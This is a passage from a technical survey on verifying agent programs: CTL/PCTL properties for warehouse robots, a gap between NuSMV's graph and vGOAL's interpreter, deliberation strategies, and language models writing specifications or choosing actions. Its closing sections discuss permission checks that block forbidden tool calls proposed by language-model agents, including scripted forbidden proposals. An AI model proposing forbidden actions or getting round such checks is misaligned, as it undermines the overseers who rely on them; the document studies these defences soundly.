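"Liveness" marks a final state. The upper formula, in CTL, is true if there is a path on which every error-free state can still lead to a final state. The lower formula is in PCTL, which adds probabilities to CTL. It is true if the probability of reaching a final state without any error on the way is greater than zero.

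Yang and Holvoet present the two as equivalent. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, defines a PCTL formula and a CTL formula as equivalent if the same states satisfy both. The following counterexample, which is not from Yang and Holvoet's paper, shows that the two formulas fail this test. It consists of a single path:

```
start --> error --> final
```

The final state repeats forever, and every step has probability 1. The start state meets the condition in the CTL formula because it has no error and a path leads from it to the final state. The error state also meets the condition, which applies only to states without errors, and the final state meets it because the system is already there. The CTL formula is therefore true at the start. The PCTL formula is false because the only path to the final state goes through the error.

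A CTL formula that matches the PCTL one must exclude errors along the whole path: E[non-errors U (non-errors and liveness)]. The lecture slides *Advanced model checking* contrast CTL's "some path" with PCTL's "positive probability". The two are equivalent for this formula because a path that reaches its destination does so in finitely many steps, and the product of finitely many positive probabilities is positive.

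The published CTL formula is even weaker than it looks. If the start state has no error, the formula is true exactly when EF liveness is true, because any path to a final state also satisfies the rest of the formula: each state on the way has the final state ahead of it. The formula therefore allows errors along the path. If the 2024 specification keeps the rule that a robot drops all its goals after a fatal error, a run in which every robot breaks down at its charger would satisfy the formula without a single delivery. Yang and Holvoet say that their two formulas give the same results, which is likely for a specification that works. The results would differ only for a faulty one.

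Both formulas can also miss a deadlock that happens on some paths but not on others. In the example with P3 and P4, suppose the rules let A2 stay at its charger for as long as it likes. On one path, A1 completes its delivery before A2 sets off, so both formulas are true. But if the robots set off together, they still block each other. Replacing the first letter of the CTL formula makes it strong enough to detect this:

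```
AG (non-errors -> EF liveness)
```

Now a final state must be reachable from every reachable state without an error. The deadlocked state has no error, but no final state can be reached from it, so the formula is false. If "liveness" also stood for completed deliveries instead of empty goal lists, the same formula would reveal another weakness. If a robot abandons a delivery after a failed pick-up and deletes the error, the state counts as error-free, but the workpiece will never reach P2 unless another robot takes over.

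Storm can also check more than whether the probability is above zero. Suppose a delivery consists of three drives, a pick-up and a drop-off, and each action succeeds with probability 0.98. The nine deliveries in the largest scenario then involve 45 actions, and the probability that all of them succeed is 0.98 to the power 45, or about 40 per cent. The published PCTL formula is true in this case, but it would also be true if the probability were one in a million. A warehouse manager would want a minimum, such as 95 per cent, which PCTL can express just as easily.

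The safety formulas do not have these problems. The CTL formula is AG safety, and the PCTL formula requires safety to hold in every state with probability 1. The two are equivalent because any path to an unsafe state has a positive probability. How useful they are depends on what the developer counts as safe. The printed list applies the battery and location requirements only to A1 and A2, so A3 could run out of charge or drive into P9 without violating any of them.

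The list also contains no requirement about collisions. If C marks P4 as idle too early, as in the previous section, it could send A1 there while A3 is still on its way. Both robots would still satisfy the requirements on the list, so the check would find no error. A suitable property would have to compare the beliefs of two robots, for example:

```
AG not (A1 at P4 and A3 at P4)
```

The developer needs 21 such conditions, one for each of the three pairs of robots at each of the seven locations that require permission. These conditions would test whether C's permissions keep the robots apart at those locations, but not on the open floor of P1.

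## Two robots and one destination: when the checked model differs from the running program

NuSMV checks a graph, but the robots follow the interpreter, so a result about the graph is useful only if the interpreter behaves the same way. In 2025, Yang and Holvoet reported that it did not. The interpreter and the program that builds the graph share the code that works out what each robot can do next. But when several robots were acting at once and one finished before the others, the two programs differed in when they moved to the next state.

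### Who gets Location5

Yang and Holvoet illustrate the difference with two robots heading for Location5. Robot1 travels from Location1 through Location2, and Robot2 travels from Location3 through Location4. The first robot to request Location5 gets access, and Robot1 has priority if both request it at the same time.

Suppose Robot1 needs 30 seconds to reach Location2 and Robot2 needs 20 seconds to reach Location4 (both times are invented):

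| Time | Running system | Checked model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Both robots set off for their intermediate locations | The same |
| 20 s | Robot2 arrives, asks for Location5 and gets it | No new state, because Robot1 is still driving |
| 30 s | Robot1 arrives, asks for Location5 and has to wait | Both robots have arrived and ask together, so Robot1 gets Location5 |

The original interpreter moved to a new state as soon as one robot completed its action. The model checker moved on only after every robot had completed its action, so its graph contains no state in which Robot2 has arrived and Robot1 is still on its way. When both drives succeed, they end at the same instant in the graph, and the rule for ties always determines the outcome, although it would seldom matter in a real warehouse.

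Either drive can also fail and leave the robot in a wrong location. If this happens only to Robot1, Robot2 gets Location5 in the model too. A property that is true of the model and false of the running system has to exclude such cases:

```
not E[(not access1 and not astray) U
      (access2 and not access1 and not astray)]
```

`access1` and `access2` mean that Robot1 and Robot2, respectively, have received access to Location5, and `astray` means that at least one robot is in a wrong location. The formula is true if there is no path on which Robot2 gets access before Robot1 while neither has gone astray. NuSMV would confirm it for the graph, but the running system violates it whenever Robot2 is faster.

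The order may not matter if both robots only have to visit Location5, but it does if Robot1 is bringing a workpiece there for Robot2 to collect. In the graph, Robot1 enters first, puts the workpiece down and leaves, and Robot2 then picks it up. In the running system, Robot2 may enter first and wait for a workpiece that Robot1 cannot deliver because Robot2 is in the way. Even a check of the complete graph would miss this deadlock, because the graph does not contain the path to it.

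The mismatch can also produce false alarms. If Robot2 is always faster and brings the workpiece that Robot1 collects, the deliveries succeed in the warehouse. But the model checker would report a deadlock, because Robot1 always enters first in the graph.

### What the equivalence theorem covered

These findings are compatible with the 2024 equivalence theorem, which relates the graph to vGOAL's written semantics. That semantics does not represent how long an action takes. In Yang and Holvoet's 2023 definition, the system moves to a new state once all agents have completed their reasoning cycles, and that step includes the effects of the chosen actions, so no state represents a gripper that is still closing.

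The graph follows this definition closely, since all the agents' actions take effect together. An interpreter that controls real robots has to wait while they drive, and the definition doesn't specify how to handle robots that finish at different times. In the same 2023 paper, Yang and Holvoet called modelling actions with a duration crucial and challenging, but then explained only how vGOAL handles errors.

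In 2024, Yang and Holvoet described the part of their program that computes the agents' decisions as identical to the interpreter's implementation. This is consistent with their later finding, because the difference was in the loop that determines when the program calls this shared code again. Sharing the decision code therefore does not guarantee that two programs go through the same states. AJPF runs the interpreter itself, but it too would find the deadlock at Location5 only if its simulated environment let the robots arrive in either order.

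The results of the 2024 checks therefore apply to robots that use the original interpreter only if the order in which actions finish does not affect whether the checked property holds.

In May 2025, Yang and Holvoet presented a faster way of building the graph and wrote that it reflects the program's "exact execution behavior". They justified this by saying that the interpreter and the model checker share the code for updating states. They did not mention the gap, and they cited the 2023 interpreter, for which the Location5 example is a counterexample to their claim. The claim is more plausible for an interpreter that waits for every robot.

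### Changing the model or changing the interpreter

Yang and Holvoet considered two ways to make the model and the program match. One was to change the model so that, like the program, it moves to a new state whenever any robot finishes. The robots would stay as responsive, but the number of states would grow exponentially.

The number of possible outcomes grows much faster with the number of robots if the model does not wait for all of them to finish. Suppose three robots are acting and each action can succeed or fail. If the model waits for all three, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. If it does not wait, each robot may also still be busy, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or 26 without the one in which no robot has finished. With ten robots, the numbers are 1,024 and 59,048. A model that does not wait would also have to record what each busy robot is doing.

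Yang and Holvoet chose the other repair and made the interpreter wait. It still sends all the robots their commands at once, but it makes new decisions only after every robot has completed its action. They only had to change the condition that ends the waiting loop. In the example, Robot2 now waits at Location4 for ten seconds until Robot1 reaches Location2. Both then request Location5, and Robot1 gets it, as in the model. Yang and Holvoet preferred this repair because it keeps the graph manageable, and they expected to recover the lost time by other means.

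The repair changes how the robots behave so that the existing check applies to them. It also changes what "first come, first served" means, because Robot2 can arrive ten seconds earlier and still go second. A developer who wants the faster robot to go first cannot get this from the repaired interpreter just by keeping the old access rule.

Waiting also makes the robots more dependent on one another. The published loop ends only when every agent's change matches an expected outcome. If Robot1 gets stuck behind a pallet and reports neither success nor failure, the interpreter makes no further decisions for any robot. This cannot happen in the model, because every action in it either succeeds or fails. A developer could add a time limit after which an overdue drive counts as a failure, as in Stringer and colleagues' design for a Mars rover.

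The repaired model still does not represent how long actions take. Waiting for another robot counts as one step, whether it lasts five seconds or five minutes, but a real robot may lose charge while it waits. The developer therefore has to allow for the longest possible wait when deciding how much charge a robot needs before it leaves.

### Long drives in short pieces

Yang and Holvoet reduce the waiting by dividing long actions into shorter ones, which they call stepwise refinement. For example, a drive from A to D becomes three drives, from A to B, B to C and C to D. The interpreter can then give the other robots new commands after each short drive.

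They tried this on a warehouse in which three robots deliver three workpieces. The original environment has seven locations: the destination (Location0), two pick-up stations (1 and 2), three charging stations (3 to 5) and the rest of the floor (6). Only one robot may occupy a location at a time. At the start, the interpreter sends Robot1 to Location1 and Robot2 to Location2. Robot3 also needs Location1, but it cannot get permission until both other robots have finished driving.

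The refined environment divides the rest of the floor into nine areas, which makes 15 locations in total. Nine of the 11 drives the robots need for their deliveries take several units of time, and Yang and Holvoet split these into short drives of about one unit each. The table gives some examples, with t1 as the unit.

| Original drive | Refined route | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 3, 8, 9, 1 | 3 t1 |
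| 4 to 2 | 4, 12, 2 | 2 t1 |
| 2 to 0 | 2, 14, 13, 11, 1, 0 | 5 t1 |
| 0 to 3 | 0, 7, 6, 8, 3 | 4 t1 |
| 1 to 0 | Unchanged | t1 |

When several robots act together, each step lasts as long as its slowest action. If Robot1 drives from 3 to 1 while Robot2 drives from 4 to 2, the unrefined step takes 3 t1, and Robot2 spends the last third waiting. If the drives are split into shorter ones, Robot2 can start picking up its workpiece while Robot1 finishes its last stretch.

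Yang and Holvoet compared the two versions, both with the rule that everyone waits:

| | Original | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 7 | 15 |
| Driving time | 26 t1 | 17 t1 |
| Charging time | t2 | t2 |
| Pick-up time | 2 t3 | 2 t3 |
| Drop-off time | 3 t4 | 2 t4 |
| States in the graph | 1,186 | 2,635 |
| Time for model checking | 41 s | 219 s |

The driving time falls by about 35 per cent, but this is a calculation, not a measurement on robots. Yang and Holvoet added up the durations of the steps in the model's longest execution, assuming that every short drive takes about t1. If braking and restarting at each intermediate location made the short drives 53 per cent longer, the saving in driving time would disappear.

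Only one robot can stand at the destination, so three robots cannot drop off their workpieces at the same time. The refined total probably omits one drop-off because it happens while another robot is driving. Leaving it out is accurate only if a drop-off takes no longer than a short drive.

Yang and Holvoet also did not compare the refined program with the original interpreter, which did not make robots wait for one another. Their figures show that refinement can recover some of the time lost to waiting, but not whether the repaired system is as fast as the original.

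Refinement can create new conflicts between robots. The route from Location2 to the destination, originally a single drive, now passes through Location1, the other pick-up station. A robot carrying a workpiece from Location2 may therefore have to wait while another robot picks one up at Location1. Yang and Holvoet write that the verification of safety and achievement properties stays the same after refinement. The formulas can stay the same, but a developer still has to check them again on the new graph, as Yang and Holvoet did.

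The new check takes 178 seconds longer. They consider this acceptable because a developer runs the check once, whereas the robots save time on every delivery. But the checking time grew more than fivefold while the number of states only roughly doubled, so further refinement could soon make the check very slow.

Yang and Holvoet hypothesise that refinement makes the number of states grow linearly, not exponentially. They argue that the extra states are intermediate steps of existing actions and do not add new kinds of behaviour. They left experiments to test this for future work, and two measurements cannot show whether the growth is linear.

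The argument is strongest if the robots move in lockstep. Two robots that each make three short drives at the same time pass through only four combinations of positions, including the start and the end. If one robot has to wait for permission while the other drives on, up to 4 × 4 = 16 combinations are possible. How fast the number of combinations grows therefore probably depends on how often the robots have to wait for each other.

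### Writing the execution strategy into the logic

Another approach is to state the interpreter's policy explicitly and prove properties of the program under that policy. In *Reasoning about agent deliberation* (2010), Alechina, Dastani and colleagues do this for SimpleAPL, a small part of the agent language 3APL. The policy, which they call a deliberation strategy, determines when the agent adopts plans and in what order it carries out their steps. They argue that most interesting properties of an agent program, such as whether it achieves its goals, depend critically on this strategy.

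Their example is an agent that is at home on a rainy morning and has two goals, to eat breakfast and to be at work. One rule gives it a plan to check the weather, take an umbrella or sunglasses, and walk to work. The other gives it a plan to eat breakfast. The agent can eat only at home, so it misses breakfast if it leaves too early. Alechina and colleagues compare four strategies:

| Strategy | What the agent may do | Both goals guaranteed? |
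|---|---|---|
| Fully interleaved | Adopt a plan or execute a step of any current plan, in any order | No |
| Non-interleaved | Adopt one plan and finish it before adopting another | No |
| Alternating, single action | Adopt a plan if possible, then execute one step of one plan | No |
| Alternating, multiple actions | Adopt a plan if possible, then execute one step of every plan | Yes |

Under the non-interleaved strategy, the agent may choose the work plan and leave without eating. Under the single-action strategy, it may adopt the breakfast plan but keep choosing steps from the work plan until it has left home. Under the multiple-action strategy, it checks the weather in the first cycle, takes its umbrella and eats breakfast in the second, and walks to work in the third. If it adopts the breakfast plan first, it eats at once.

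Even this guarantee depends on the length of the plan. If the developer removed the step of taking an umbrella or sunglasses, the agent could check the weather in the first cycle and walk to work in the second cycle, before it ran the breakfast step.

Alechina and colleagues translate the program into propositional dynamic logic (PDL), which can express what is true after some or all executions of a program. A separate set of axioms describes the strategy, so the developer can examine another strategy by replacing the axioms without changing the translated program. The axioms use markers that record whether a plan has started, taken a step or failed. For example, the fully interleaved strategy lets the agent apply a rule if that rule's own plan is not already running, whereas the non-interleaved strategy requires that no plan is running.

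In *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007), Alechina, Dastani and colleagues proved that their logic matches the written semantics of SimpleAPL for two strategies. In 2010, Alechina and colleagues proved such a match for all four. A theorem prover can then check properties automatically, but in the worst case the time this takes is triple exponential in the size of the program.

A similar logic for vGOAL could include one set of axioms for an interpreter that responds to the first robot to finish and another for an interpreter that waits for all of them. The property about Location5 would then be provable only with the second set, showing the developer that it depends on waiting. As it stands, SimpleAPL's logic cannot represent this example because it covers only a single agent whose beliefs are correct and whose actions always succeed. It also treats each action as indivisible, so no other event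 can occur while a robot is driving.

SimpleAPL's interpreter chooses the order of the agent's steps, but an interpreter for warehouse robots cannot choose which robot arrives first. Unless the interpreter waits for all the robots, the axioms would have to allow every order of arrival, which would bring back many of the combinations that Yang and Holvoet wanted to avoid.

A proof also applies only if the interpreter follows the strategy in the axioms. Doan, Alechina and Logan, in *The agent programming language Meta-APL*, present a language in which the developer writes the strategy alongside the agent program. The developer can then read and change the strategy without searching the interpreter's code for it.

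## Language models as authors of specifications and as decision-makers

People wrote nearly all the agent programs described so far, and an interpreter derived the decisions from them. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text, can do either job. It can write plans or formulas for a conventional checker to examine, or choose the actions itself within explicit rules. This difference affects what can be guaranteed, because a checker can examine a written plan before the robot moves but cannot examine a choice the model has not yet made.

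### Plans for a goal without a plan

An AgentSpeak agent fails if it has a goal but no applicable plan. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends the language so that the agent queries a language model for new plans instead. The test agent has to reach an object called home on a grid. It can move one cell at a time in eight directions and perceives only the neighbouring cells. The prompt lists the agent's goals, beliefs and actions, with English explanations supplied by the programmer. The model may introduce new goals and beliefs but not new actions.

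According to Ciatto and colleagues, a good answer would contain these three plans, slightly simplified here:

```
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D)  <- move(D).
+!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _)
    <- ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

The first applies when the agent has arrived, the second when the object is in a neighbouring cell, and the third when the agent has to explore. `random_free_dir` is an invented goal, so the agent has to get a plan for it from the model too.

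Ciatto and colleagues ran the task five times with each of four models:

| Model | Runs that reached home | Errors, average per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 1 misused goal |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | None of the kinds counted |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 1 misused belief, 0.2 misused goals, 0.4 useless plans |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | None of the kinds counted |

The error counts explain little, since the model with the fewest successes made none of the counted errors. Five runs are also too few to rank the models. A model that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

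The successful runs do not show that the plans always work. Even the example that Ciatto and colleagues give for `random_free_dir` could fail, because it accepts any free direction other than "here" and nothing in it makes the choice random. If the interpreter always takes the first matching belief, and north comes before south, an agent at the north end of a narrow corridor will move back and forth forever. It can only go south at first, but one step later north is free again, so it goes back. A model checker that followed the interpreter's order would find this loop, but Ciatto and colleagues tested the plans only by running them.

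A checker can examine a generated plan in the same way as a handwritten one if there is time. Ciatto and colleagues note that a language model may take many seconds to answer, and recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan. A full model check could add minutes or hours to the wait. Léveillé's ATLantis avoids this delay by preparing its plans in advance, but it requires a model of the environment, whereas the language model requires only names and descriptions.

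Robol and Giorgini go further with agents that use a language model to discover new goals and write new code while they run. A check before the agent runs covers only its original program. "All goals" no longer refers to a fixed list, so a developer would have to say in advance which new goals the agent may adopt.

These results also leave open how well language models write agent programs in general. In the position statement *Towards using LLMs to (co-)create agent(ic) systems*, Winikoff reports that Claude Sonnet 4 could write code in several agent languages, including Jason and GOAL, whereas Gemini could write Jason code but failed with two of the other languages. He asks whether the field needs its own benchmarks. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark for a commercial agent language. It has 30 tasks that involve writing a program from a description, 40 that involve repairing one that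 does not compile, and 30 that involve improving a working one. It tests each program that compiles on sample dialogues.

### A wrong formula that passes every check

A developer could instead write the agent program by hand and have a language model write the properties. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from software documents and had six models translate each five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and found about three quarters correct. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83 per cent correct, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63 per cent. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas) and wording a basic statement badly (29). Another 23 formulas could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

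These rates are too low for a model to translate a whole list of requirements reliably. If a model translates each of ten requirements correctly with probability 0.83, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 16 per cent of the time.

Short requirements were not always easier. The models correctly translated a requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard in all 30 attempts, because it stated its sequence of events explicitly. They succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts with a shorter one, which allows manual override of a system except during two conditions, EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini produced this formula for it:

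```
G((a & !e & !h) -> X p)
```

Here `a` means that an automatic mode is active, `e` and `h` stand for EMCON and HERO, and `p` means that the system permits manual override. `G` means "always" and `X` means "in the next state". The formula requires the system to permit override in ordinary conditions but requires nothing during EMCON or HERO. If `e` is true, the part before the arrow is false, so the implication is true whatever the value of `p`.

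Suppose the system permits override at all times, which clearly breaks the requirement. The formula still passes the usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the formula well formed? | Yes |
| Can any run satisfy it? | Yes, for example one in which override is always possible |
| Can any run violate it? | Yes, for example one in which override is never possible in automatic mode |
| Does this system satisfy it? | Yes |

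The missing part is `G((e | h) -> !p)`, which forbids override during either condition. A model checker cannot detect the omission, because the original requirement is not part of its input. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls such mistakes "silent failures". In that study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements without examples in the prompt.

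Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured how often automatic checks miss wrong formulas. Their system rejects any formula that is malformed, that no run can satisfy, or that every run satisfies. On their test set, 86 per cent of the system's formulas passed these checks, but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula, so about two thirds of those that passed were wrong. The 28 per cent success rate is much lower than Newcomb and Ochoa's, but the tasks differ, since Quansah and Bonnah used a small model, prescribed the basic statements in advance and included deeply nested formulas.

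In a sample of 100 undetected errors, 41 concerned the scope of an operator and 28 came from confusing similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until". Using "weak until" in place of "until" can remove an achievement property. "The robot holds the parcel until it has delivered it" requires a delivery, but with "weak until" the robot may hold the parcel forever.

Writing a whole specification is harder than writing one formula. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), language models wrote specifications in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its states and the steps between them. At most 26.6 per cent of the attempts had valid syntax, and only 8.6 per cent passed the model checker under the best prompting strategy. The best results came from small models, such as a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

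*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) presents a method in which a language model translates a plan into input for the model checker NuSMV and also writes the property to be checked. NuSMV therefore checks one of the language model's outputs against another. If both omit the battery, the check succeeds for the same reason as when a developer leaves out the transition to the flat-battery state.

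Newcomb and Ochoa recommend having the model explain each formula in English and drawing it as a timeline, so that people without training in logic can judge it. A developer could also ask the requester for a few runs that the formula must reject. One run with manual override during EMCON would expose the error above.

### Why nobody can list a language model's choices

In agent toolkits such as the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain and LangGraph, the language model itself decides what to do next. The program sends the model a task, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment service. The model's reply names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

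AJPF can explore a Gwendolen program because each state has a manageable number of continuations and the program often returns to earlier states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, by contrast, has 10²⁵⁰ possible replies of 50 fragments. Most are nonsense, but a checker has no rules from which to derive the reasonable ones, as it would with a GOAL program. The conversation also grows with every step, so the system almost never returns to an earlier state. The provider may even change the model when the developer hasn't changed the program.

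A developer can still replace the model with a stand-in that may give any reply, just as Dennis and colleagues replaced outer space with a program that sends arbitrary beliefs. This leaves a manageable number of cases to check, because the surrounding rules treat all replies that name a forbidden tool alike. If none of the stand-in's possible replies can lead to a forbidden action, the real model's replies cannot either.

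Achievement properties no longer hold after this replacement, because the stand-in may choose the wrong tool forever, so the graph contains paths on which the agent never finishes its task. The GOAL proofs exclude such paths by assuming fairness, but nothing justifies that assumption for a language model.

### Rules that hold whatever the model proposes

Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, build a programming language, Touba, around this kind of guarantee. They call the approach probabilistic agentic programming. It calculates no probabilities; the name refers to systems that contain unpredictable components, such as language models. They compare it with BDI languages and with the three toolkits, which differ mainly in what the developer writes and what chooses the actions:

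| | BDI language | Agent toolkit | Touba |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer writes | Beliefs, goals, and plans or rules | Instructions in English, tools and ordinary program code | Instructions in English, and which tools and callers each agent may use |
| What chooses the next action | The interpreter | The language model | The language model |
| Where the limits on actions are | In the conditions of plans and rules | Often spread over prompts, settings and code | In the agent program and the settings for its tools |

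The toolkits can also pause for human approval and record what an agent did. Lo and colleagues' point is that a developer has to assemble the limits from separate parts, whereas Touba ties them to a particular agent. In their example, one agent receives invoices and another enters them in a register:

```
agent InvoiceClerk
  responsibility "Register the supplied invoice ID."
  uses RegisterInvoice
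  callable_by agent InvoiceDesk

agent InvoiceDesk
  responsibility "Delegate invoice registration."
  uses InvoiceClerk
```

If the model proposes that InvoiceDesk write to the register directly, the program refuses because InvoiceDesk is not allowed to use the `RegisterInvoice` tool. The sentence after `responsibility` is an instruction for the model, and the program does not check whether the agent follows it.

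Lo and colleagues prove their guarantee for a simplified model of the mechanism. A tool call can start only if it passes eight checks, including ones on the caller, the type of the values and access to stored data. The run must also be active, the agent must have calls left, and a person must have approved the call if the rules require it.

The proof follows a run step by step, starting from a state in which no tool has run. Only one of the mechanism's eleven transition rules can start a tool, and only if all these conditions hold. The language model's replies count as data and cannot change the conditions, so every tool call in the run satisfies them, even if the replies are wrong or malicious. Lo and colleagues also had a program explore 203,712 states of the mechanism, and the program caught all ten versions from which they had deliberately removed a check.

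The guarantee holds only if the checks are correct and every action passes through them. The proof does not cover tools that are faulty or do more than described, or Touba's actual compiler, which Lo and colleagues tested but did not prove correct. In the simplified model, a human approves one particular tool call, whereas a checkpoint in Touba only lets a paused program continue.

The proof also does not show that the agent will finish its task, since an agent whose model never answers satisfies the proven property. Like vGOAL's run-time check, the mechanism can also stop an agent halfway. In one scripted test, an agent limited to one tool call registered an invoice and then attempted a second call. The program refused that call, but the first entry stayed in the register. This did no harm in the test, but an agent that had paid for an order could reach its limit before recording the payment.

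### What 1,225 runs showed

Lo and colleagues also tested complete tasks, such as approving a purchase, reconciling invoices and comparing prices. They used seven tasks, seven models and five methods, with five repetitions of each combination. Two of the methods were versions of Touba with the same rules. The structured version asks the model for a decision in Touba's own format, and the native version offers the permitted tools in the format of the model's provider. For nearly all tasks, success depended on the stored result and not on the model's claim to have finished. Each method had 245 runs:

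| Method | Successful | Wrong result | Stopped at the limit of 12 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touba, native | 240 | 5 | 0 |
| LangGraph | 236 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 228 | 1 | 16 |
| LangChain | 228 | 2 | 15 |
| Touba, structured | 226 | 19 | 0 |

The choice of model mattered more than the method. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, accounted for 48 of the 67 failures, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon completed every run. The tasks were therefore too easy to reveal differences between the methods when the model was strong. The developers could also see the tasks while building the system, so results on new tasks could be worse.

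Touba refused no tool calls for lack of permission in these runs. All the evidence of refusals comes from scripted tests, in which Lo and colleagues supplied the forbidden proposals. The native version's higher success rate therefore cannot be due to its rules preventing mistakes. The structured version also had the same rules, and its success rate was the lowest.

All five failures of the native version occurred in the purchasing task. The agent took only permitted actions and obtained an approval before placing its order, as it should, but the recorded values did not meet the conditions of the request.

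### Combining the two traditions

A BDI program can be checked in advance but fails when nobody has written a suitable plan, while a language model can respond to almost any request but offers no comparable guarantee. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures make language models competent planners. It examined, among others, the claims that an agent respects constraints at every step and recognises when it cannot achieve a goal. An interpreter with explicit rules could do at least part of this work.

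How much of a system can be checked depends on which parts of it use a language model. Luckcuck and colleagues' design for nuclear waste stores uses no learned components for high-level decisions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write the plans in simplified English and a language model judges whether a plan's context follows from the agent's beliefs. A checker could still examine the plans, but it would have to allow for a wrong judgement at every choice between them.

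*SPA* (2026) proposes that the language model write a complete plan before the agent acts. The plan language allows only a few kinds of steps, such as reading, branching and acting, so a checker can trace where information would go without running the plan. This again makes it possible to inspect the model's choices, but a plan that handles information safely may still not do what the user asked.

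In such a system, a rule that blocks rare forbidden actions could be worth having even if it never improves the success rate. Lo and colleagues' results support the objection that the verified part is too small to matter, because Touba's rules stopped nothing in 490 runs and all 24 of its failures were permitted actions with wrong results. But 490 runs of seven harmless tasks are weak evidence about rare events. If a model proposed a forbidden payment once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing none in 490 independent runs would be about 61 per cent. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would face about ten such proposals daily.

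Developers can also enlarge the verified part. In the purchasing task, a rule could block any order that does not meet the conditions of the request. This would have prevented the five wrong orders, but the agent would still not have placed the right ones. To ensure the right orders, the developer would have to specify which product to order, from whom and in what sequence, which is most of the plan that the language model was supposed to supply.
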